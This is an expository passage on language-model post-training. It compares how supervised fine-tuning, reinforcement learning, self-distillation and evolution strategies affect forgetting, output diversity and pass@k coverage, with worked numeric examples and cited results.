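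| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from other models** | SFT | SimPO, which trains on pairs |
| **The current model's responses** | 1–0 REINFORCE, which ignores wrong responses | GRPO |

1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small divergence, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from on-policy data.

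The on-policy half of this comparison is a weak test because negative examples could hardly have made a large difference there. When the current model generates the data, subtracting the average reward leaves the average update unchanged, so ignoring wrong responses and penalizing them push the policy in the same direction on average. GRPO mainly weights problems differently and reduces noise.

Another limitation is that the offline methods, SFT and SimPO, used responses from other models, so their data were both fixed and unlike what the base model would usually write. SFT on a fixed set of the base model's own correct responses would separate these two properties.

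### Two fixed datasets that closed the gap

In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could construct an ideal dataset. For each image, they took the base network's probabilities, removed the labels with the wrong parity, and drew training labels from the remaining distribution, which is the filtered model. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off of any method they tried.

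Suppose the base network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% on a picture of a 4, and the odd labels 10% in total. The filtered model gives each even label 20%, and its divergence from the base network is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. One of the ordinary SFT datasets gave every even digit the label 0. A network that learns this perfectly is just as accurate as the filtered model, but its divergence is log(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71.

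For the other control, they trained a network with reinforcement learning, recorded its outputs, and used these as a fixed dataset for SFT on a new copy of the base network. The copy matched the RL-trained network on both the new and the old task, within the noise.

The controls suggest that the distribution a network learns matters more than the training loop that produced it. If on-policy updates protected old abilities in some other way, SFT should have caused more forgetting even with these labels. But both controls come from a task with only ten possible labels, where the ideal distribution is easy to calculate. To get that distribution for a language model, a developer would have to sample from the base model and keep the correct responses, which is impractical if only one in a million is correct. The other dataset can be made only after the reinforcement learning is done. A fixed dataset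 can record a good solution, but on-policy training may still be the most efficient way to find one.

SFT can cause errors even when every answer in its dataset is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Its model chooses between two meanings and can word each in several ways, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" share one meaning. It outputs the wording with the highest score. Suppose the right meaning is ahead by 1 on average, but SFT has taught the model to favour one wording of the wrong meaning, which adds 1.5 to that wording's score on an old prompt. The model then gives the wrong answer.

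Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions SFT causes such errors on an earlier task, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among wordings and that reinforcement learning follows the exact gradient, which keeps equally good wordings equally likely. Sampling noise would make some of them more likely than others, so real reinforcement learning can develop preferences too, but a teacher's habits do not determine them.

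### Does policy gradient find the nearest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem, which would explain why reinforcement learning ends near the base model. With rewards of 1 and 0, it says, policy gradient converges to the policy with the smallest D(π ‖ π_base) among those that are always correct and that the network can represent. This is the filtered model if the network can represent it. The proof treats training as two alternating steps:

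1. Take the current model's responses and keep the correct ones. Of all distributions that give only correct responses, this one is nearest to the current model.
2. Fit the model to the responses from step 1.

The proof requires the fit in step 2 to be exact, or at least the errors over all rounds to have a finite sum. With an exact fit, a flexible model becomes the filtered model in the first round and doesn't change after that. Policy gradient instead takes one small step towards the responses it has kept, then samples again.

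In the running example, the base model gives pairing a probability of 0.30, adding one by one 0.10, and wrong responses 0.60, so its correct responses are 75% pairing and 25% adding one by one. With a separate logit for each response, a gradient step of size 1 on these correct responses raises the logit of pairing by 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 and that of adding one by one by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which changes their ratio from 3:1 to about 4:1. If the 75:25 dataset stayed fixed, later steps would correct this overshoot and the model would settle at 3:1. But an on-policy learner replaces the dataset with correct responses from the changed model, which are split about 80:20, so the overshoot becomes part of the next target. In this case, on-policy training moves the learner away from the nearest solution, the 3:1 model that SFT on the first set of correct responses would have reached.

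The natural gradient reaches the filtered model, and a KL penalty would also keep the 3:1 ratio. But *RL's Razor* trained its language models with GRPO and no KL penalty, so the theorem does not cover them.

Its other assumptions also cause problems. The detailed version requires that every policy in the family gives every response a positive probability and that some policy in the family is always correct. Both can hold only if no response is wrong. Allowing probabilities of zero fixes this conflict, but the claim about small errors still fails. Suppose the first fit ends at 50:50 instead of 75:25, an error of 0.13, and every later fit is exact. The errors add up to 0.13, yet the model stays at 50:50 forever. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks generally lack the geometry the proof assumes, and that this may prevent exact convergence.

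The softmax gradient does not reach the nearest solution, but a weaker claim holds. The gradient moves the model towards responses that the base model already gives often, and those are never very far from the base model. The table compares several end points in the running example.

| Model | Pairing | Adding one by one | Wrong | D(π ‖ π_base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model with 99% accuracy | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.86 |
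| Softmax gradient at 99% accuracy | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.02 |
| Filtered model | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Softmax gradient in the long run | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.20 |
| SFT on solutions that all add one by one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

SFT on a correct solution that the base model gives once in a million would lead to a divergence of 13.8. A model that always gives the most common correct response gets closer to that figure when a problem has many correct responses. If a thousand of them share a probability of 0.4 almost equally, its divergence is about 7.8, compared with 0.92 for the filtered model.

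The theorem is about D(π ‖ π_base), but the best predictor of forgetting was D(π_base ‖ π). This difference matters little, because the same distribution minimizes both divergences at any given accuracy. That distribution keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones.

### Fixed responses from the base model

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the work on the four methods. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and the number puzzle Countdown. Their ordinary SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For a variant called Self-SFT, they sampled five responses per prompt from the base model and kept all the correct ones.

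The table gives the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
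| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. REINFORCE, which here uses no advantage estimate, also caused little forgetting, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against Lai and colleagues. The evidence is strong on general knowledge, where REINFORCE gained almost as much as SFT without any loss. It is weaker on Countdown because REINFORCE gained so little there. On instruction following, REINFORCE gained about as much as GRPO but lost more than twice as much on other tasks, so GRPO's advantage estimate may have helped there.

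Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, although its training data came from the base model. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with ordinary SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. This seems to contradict the toy experiment, because the base model's correct responses are samples from the filtered model, which is the ideal distribution in *RL's Razor*.

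The difference may come from how well the network learned that distribution. The toy task has only ten labels, so a network can easily learn their proportions. A language model that sees at most five responses per prompt, twice each, may instead learn those particular texts. The divergences for Llama fit this explanation. A model that had learned the filtered distribution but was still wrong 1% of the time would have a divergence D(π_base ‖ π) of about 1.6 from a base model that is right half the time. Chen and colleagues measured 39 for Self-SFT and 4 for GRPO, which are apparently totals over whole responses. For the smallest Qwen model, though, Self-SFT had a divergence of only 3 and still lost 14 points.

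Sampling a new dataset from the current model at the start of each epoch, or pass through the prompts, removed most of the forgetting. On two Qwen models, this Iterative-SFT was about as accurate as ordinary SFT or better, with little or no loss on other tasks. SFT on responses recorded during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO, consistent with the toy experiment on an RL-trained network's outputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that data need to be only approximately on-policy. However, Iterative-SFT also trains on more distinct responses than Self-SFT. Sampling new responses from the unchanged base model at every epoch would show whether the model needs its own latest responses or just new ones.

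To explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues simulate the two directions of the KL divergence with bell curves, one for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the learner can represent only a single curve, it forgets slightly less under the direction that corresponds to SFT. If it can represent two, the direction that corresponds to reinforcement learning can move one and leave the other in place, though this protection weakens when the new task lies far from both starting curves. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives reinforcement learning a target that already includes the old behaviour, so its analysis assumes part of the advantage it is meant to explain.

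### How well does divergence predict forgetting?

Later results support a link between divergence and forgetting but suggest it is weaker. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to be safe and helpful, then fine-tuned them on school maths with many settings. Safety and helpfulness both declined as the divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped sharply when the divergence reached around 0.3 per token. The runs differed mainly in how aggressively the models were trained, so they provide little evidence on whether divergence can explain differences between methods.

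Across methods, models and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variance. For example, the smallest Llama model diverged less after Self-SFT on general knowledge than after ordinary SFT, but forgot more. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), forgetting rose with divergence on one dataset and often fell with it on another, though each correlation is based on only six runs.

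*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of the networks' internal circuits than SFT did. The networks trained with reinforcement learning also learned the new task more slowly, which could explain some of the difference.

### Can SFT forget as little?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the on-policy explanation. It repeats the case in which Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task with essentially no loss on the others. In a test of tool use, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by about one point but kept the score on the old tasks more than nine points higher.

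Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT. The model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. Smaller batches may explain the different outcome, because they allow more small updates in the same number of epochs. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, but they never trained their language models with a learning rate below 10⁻⁵, so they may have missed the gentlest forms of SFT.

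Joshi and colleagues mostly make comparisons with on-policy self-distillation, which uses a fixed set of outside demonstrations. Self-distillation preserved old abilities over a wider range of settings than SFT did, but it also caused a lot of forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task. On-policy data therefore seem to make forgetting easier to avoid, but don't seem necessary for avoiding it.

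The source of the fixed data also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions from a Qwen3 model as SFT data for a smaller Qwen3 model and for a Gemma model, which belongs to a different family. The Gemma model showed forgetting on many more tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data, the smaller Qwen3 model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

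### On-policy training that loses diversity

A model can stay close to the base model without giving varied answers. In the running example, a model that always pairs has a divergence of only 1.20 from the base model, half that of a model that always adds one by one. On-policy self-distillation also pushes the model towards common responses, because the student's own demonstrations mostly show its usual approach.

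Nicolicioiu and colleagues isolated this effect in a problem with 100 actions in four equal blocks, where actions in the first and third blocks earn a reward. GRPO kept choosing actions from both rewarded blocks with every size of KL penalty they tried. Self-distillation ended up choosing only from the rewarded block that the base policy slightly favoured, however strong the penalty.

They found a similar loss on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives average accuracy with one attempt and the share of questions a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

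| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | Self-distillation, 1 attempt | GRPO, 16 attempts | Self-distillation, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 71.9% | 72.7% | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation was better with a single attempt but worse with 16, because its later attempts mostly repeated the first. Using three demonstrations at a time did not help. On the graph puzzles, more varied demonstrations from other models did not help either, and the students still used few different routes.

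The standard measure of variety, the average entropy of the next token, can miss this loss. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy and more varied wording than the GRPO models, but their answers varied less and they solved fewer questions in 16 attempts.

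## Can training reach behaviours that the starting model almost never shows?

Reinforcement learning can turn a behaviour that the base model almost never produces into a common one, as long as easier successes lead up to it. In most experiments on single maths problems, however, training mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. If training never did more than that, it would only be choosing among a fixed pool of candidates, each a single behaviour that the base model already produces, such as one worked solution.

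### Success within k attempts

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers let it try each problem many times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p, researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k responses contains a correct one:

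pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With two correct responses out of eight, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 1%. After training, the model solves the easier one in 80% of attempts and the harder one in 0.01%.

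| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40.0% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. Many researchers read such crossing curves as evidence that training only redistributes probability. A model with new abilities should solve problems that the base model still fails after many attempts, so its lead should not disappear with more attempts.

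### The evidence from crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. The maths experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, mostly trained with GRPO. The trained models did better on every benchmark with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

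They also checked which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

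To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

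The decline does not always occur. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model.

Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's responses. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. This suggests that training had not produced an unfamiliar kind of reasoning on those problems. But a small difference in perplexity can correspond to a large difference in the probability of a whole response. If the perplexity of a 1,000-token response rises by 2%, the response becomes about 400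 million times less probable.

By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every value of k tested. Because the training data came from a different model, they were not limited to solutions the base model itself sampled.

### Reweighting alone would not lower pass@k

The reweighting view does not predict the fall in pass@256 that makes the curves cross. If training moved each problem's responses towards the tilted distribution, the probability of a correct response would rise on every problem, and so would pass@k for every k. The filtered model, which Dymetman treats as the natural target for rewards of 1 and 0, would solve every problem on the first attempt. Pass@256 fell, so some problems became harder for the model.

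Shared parameters are a likely cause of the decline, because an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. If training makes one approach dominant everywhere, the model may fail on problems that need a different one. Losing variety among correct solutions to a problem does not by itself lower pass@k on that problem, since any correct solution counts. The decline also appeared on the training problems, so a failure to generalize to new problems does not fully explain it. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's entropy, the base model still had the higher pass@k at large k, so less random outputs do not fully explain the decline either.

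### ProRL and longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their results. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, aims to keep a model exploring for much longer. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and combines GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and other measures to keep the model's outputs varied. Its developers reported that long training expanded what the model could solve.

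In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of them also worked on the ProRL paper, so this was not an outside test. Of 3,404 questions in maths and other fields, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. Losses also exceeded gains in the first version of ProRL and in the five trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that they tested.

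The results varied greatly between types of puzzle:

- On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the base model in 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.
- On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.
- On three other types, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

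Long training therefore expands the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, but not on average across all tasks.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same set of maths problems with SFT and with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 41% with one attempt per problem, and the SFT model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%, so SFT increased coverage and DAPO reduced it.

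### Lucky guesses, remembered answers and too few attempts

A model given thousands of attempts may reach the right answer by chance, through a wrong derivation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Language models do not guess evenly, but Wu and colleagues, who used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most of their maths comparisons, acknowledge that even rare false successes can matter at that scale. False successes probably favour base models, because their final answers vary more and so are more often right by luck.

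Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school problems, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems whose answers a model could guess, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. Programs are also hard to get right by luck because they have to pass a series of tests, and the curves for programming crossed too. Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, although it may inflate the results with thousands of attempts.

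Contamination is another possible source of error. If the base model saw a test problem and its solution during pretraining, it may reproduce the solution from memory once in a few hundred attempts. Under pass@k, this would count as an ability, and reinforcement learning would then seem to have uncovered reasoning when the model was only recalling the solution. But the curves also crossed on the leg-counting puzzles, which are generated by a program, so memorization is an unlikely explanation there.

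Too few attempts cause the opposite error, because a rare ability looks like a missing one. If a model fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (the 95% upper confidence bound). After 256 failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 8,192 it is 0.04%. Results also vary between two sets of samples from the same model. If the model solves a problem once in k attempts on average, it has a 23% chance of solving it only in the first set of k attempts and the same chance of solving it only in the second. A few newly solved problems therefore prove little unless clearly fewer problems have been lost.

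### What "outside the support" can mean

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so a language model's support includes every text within the length limit. Any language model is therefore a reweighting of any other, even one with random parameters. People sometimes say that reinforcement learning cannot leave the support of the base model, which is true but rules out almost nothing.

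In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define a new capability as solving a question that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. Under a softmax, there are no such questions, because the model always has some chance of writing the right answer. They measure whether the base model succeeds within 64 attempts, which is sensible but doesn't match their definition. Wu and colleagues instead set a threshold above zero and ask whether the probability of success on a question exceeds it.

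However, the sampling rule can make some solutions impossible to produce. Yue and colleagues tested their models with top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token outside this set, the solution has zero probability, no matter how many attempts the model gets. Without the cut-off, the same network might produce it occasionally.

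Otherwise, "outside the support" can only mean too rare to find with a given number of samples. A behaviour's rarity in the output is also a poor guide to how far the parameters have to move. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one fixed vector to the internal state at each layer. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard fine-tuning method that trains about a hundred times as many parameters. They conclude that the base models already had the abilities and needed only a small change to use them. But the same method taught the models an arbitrary lookup table, which no base model could have known, so a small change can add information as well as bring out abilities the model already has. They studied supervised adaptation, and reinforcement learning might work differently.

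### From one in a billion to common in three steps

Suppose a hard problem requires three unusual moves, and the base model makes each one with probability 1 in 1,000 once it has made the earlier ones. Its probability of producing the full solution is then one in a billion. Suppose the training set also contains easier problems, some that need only the first move and others that need the first two. Training on each type raises the probability of the newest move to 50%, and this gain carries over to the other problems.

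| Stage | Problems needing one move | Problems needing two | Problems needing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| After learning the first move | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| After learning the second | 50% | 25% | 1 in 4,000 |
| After learning the third | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The learner needs on average 1,000 attempts to find the first success on the easiest problems, 2,000 on the next type and 4,000 on the hardest. Even if it needs a hundred successes at each stage, the total is 700,000 attempts. Finding a hundred full solutions by sampling from the base model would take about 100 billion attempts.

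A fixed dataset of the base model's own successes would not allow this. A million attempts at each type of problem would yield about a thousand solutions to problems that need one move, about one to problems that need two, and almost certainly none to problems that need three. The on-policy learner succeeds because its later samples come from a model that already makes the earlier moves. At each stage, it reinforces only responses that the current model already gives occasionally. Training therefore changes which texts the learner can find in practice, although the set of possible texts stays the same.

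The argument depends on two conditions. The intermediate moves must earn reward, either on easier problems or through partial credit, because GRPO makes no update when every response in a group fails. The moves must also transfer from the problems where the model learned them to problems that combine them with new moves.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training scheme around the first condition. They sorted maths problems by how many attempts the current model needed, then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve within 256. They then trained it with GRPO, and ran the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement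 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some help from a teacher on problems at the edge of a model's ability can therefore extend what the model can solve, but the result does not show that on-policy training can do this alone.

### Do trained models combine skills?

The second condition has mixed support. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes that the training problems had not required. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult.

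*Composition-RL* (2026) links maths problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on chains of two problems gave higher accuracy on chains of three than training on the original problems did.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

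The skill clearly transferred to longer chains. But models trained on single problems already solved 40–70% of these chains, so the experiment does not show that training reached a behaviour that had been very rare.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Its models trained separately on each maths skill in a pair and often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Unlike the models in *Composition-RL*, these models were never rewarded for combining two skills. In the three-step example, they would have learned each move only on its own.

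### Agents that act over many turns

Long tasks with tools allow more such combinations, because an agent can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained with GRPO solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed, but failed one that the base model had solved. The gains and losses were the same on questions that needed two independent searches.

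These numbers are small. On maths problems, which were not in the training data, the model gained three and lost three, which looks like sampling noise. On the search questions, ten or more of the twelve changes would be gains only about 2% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The expansion at 64 attempts is therefore probably real, though the base model might catch up with more attempts. SFT on expert solutions to the same training problems reduced the number of sequential questions solved to 73. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the agent towards search strategies that the base model already used, and improved how it used the information it found. By their account, reweighting parts of a task can produce success on whole tasks that the base model rarely completes.

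Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern on four types of task. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested. But their advantage depended on how many turns the agents had. The table gives the share of tasks that a four-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts.

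| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software functions | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying databases | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

When placed in the same situations as the base model, the trained agent chose better actions in about two thirds of cases just after a mistake, but in only 43% of cases overall on the grid and 47% in programming. An on-policy learner practises recovering from its own mistakes, and much of the improvement seems to have come from this practice.

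Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained agent's behaviour was under the base model, on command-line tasks. On average, the log probability of the agent's actions was about 2 lower than that of the base model's own actions, which makes an action roughly a seventh as likely. A single action that much less likely is still ordinary, but over 20 actions the difference compounds to a factor of about 10¹⁷. For whole successful runs, including the reasoning between actions, the trained agent assigned its own text about e²²⁸ times the probability that the base model did. The base model would therefore practically never write these particular runs, although it could still complete some of the same tasks in other ways.

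## Are evolution strategies and population-based training selection?

In both methods, the candidates are parameter settings. Population-based training selects whole models, although ordinary reinforcement learning improves them between selections. Modern evolution strategies also score many models but then discard them all, so they involve less selection than their name suggests.

### How an evolution strategy moves

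An evolution strategy starts from a network with parameters θ, called the parent, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N. Each is a list with one number per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make N offspring with parameters θ + σε_i, where σ sets the size of the perturbations. (It has nothing to do with the S-shaped function of earlier sections.)
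3. Let each offspring answer the training problems, record its average reward R_i, subtract the population's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is Z_i.
4. Delete the offspring and move the parent to

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σ_i Z_i ε_i,

where α is the step size. If offspring with a higher value of some parameter mostly scored above average, the sum raises that parameter.

The method climbs a smoothed objective, which is the average reward of the whole cloud of possible offspring:

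J_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], with gradient ∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) · ε].

The gradient is derived as in REINFORCE, with a full parameter setting in place of a response. For a setting drawn from a normal distribution around θ, the score (the gradient of the log density with respect to θ) is ε/σ. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the length of the step, but with a large population the average step still points up the slope of J_σ. As long as σ, the problems and the checker stay the same, each θ has one fixed value of J_σ.

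This score differs from the expected reward J(θ). In the two-action example at θ = −7, the slope of J is 0.0009. With σ = 4, offspring pick the good action about 5% of the time on average, and the smoothed objective is about 27 times as steep as J. Smoothing also lowers narrow peaks, because a setting whose neighbours all do badly gets a low score even if it does well itself.

### From keeping the better model to estimating a gradient

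The original evolution strategy was a simple form of selection. In the version that Ingo Rechenberg published in 1965, one parent produced one offspring, and the better of the two became the next parent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changed. Natural evolution strategies, developed by Daan Wierstra and colleagues, moved the parent by a weighted sum of all the perturbations, so an offspring could be useful without beating the parent. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues applied a simplified version to Atari games and other large reinforcement learning problems. Later analyses treated it as a way of estimating a gradient from rewards alone.

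In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 offspring. They report that earlier applications used 10,000 or more offspring for networks with at most a few million parameters, so a good estimate had seemed to need a large population. Each offspring always generated its most probable next token, so differences in reward came from the parameters and not from random sampling. The method needs no backpropagation, the calculation of how each parameter affected the output, so it uses much less memory than GRPO.

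On Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported higher accuracy than PPO or GRPO for all seven models they tested. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different one of GRPO, and mostly found GRPO ahead. Both groups tested two of the same models on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
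|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Much of the disagreement is about GRPO's accuracy on the Qwen model, which differs by over 40 points between the two papers, possibly because of the software, training settings or testing method. On three sets of maths problems, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in five of six comparisons, by about four points at most, and slightly behind in the sixth. So a population of 30 can clearly train a language model, but whether it does so better than GRPO remains open.

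### When every offspring is worse than the parent

Thirty perturbations seem too few to estimate a gradient accurately over billions of parameters, so the method might instead work by finding a few good offspring and moving towards them. Dailey and colleagues tested this possibility by also scoring the parent at every iteration, which the method does not require.

The main experiments trained a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Each run had 500 iterations with 30 offspring per iteration, and every offspring answered the same 800 problems in every iteration. At first, a good share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, this share fell to about zero and mostly stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a different seven-billion-parameter language model and with a small image classifier of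 60,000 parameters that started from random values. Scoring on fewer problems weakened the effect, because noisier scores put some offspring ahead of the parent by luck.

To find out why the offspring are worse, Dailey and colleagues took models from several stages of training and perturbed each one 300 times at each of several perturbation sizes. For the untrained base model, larger perturbations made rewards more variable but hardly changed their average. After 100 iterations of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the reward, and after 500 they lowered it more. Training had moved the parent to a region where almost any large random change makes it worse.

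This damage is nearly the same for all offspring, because in a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations of a given σ have almost exactly the same length and so move each offspring about equally far from the parent. The offspring differ slightly in how far their perturbations happen to point uphill. The update subtracts the mean reward, which cancels the shared loss and keeps these differences.

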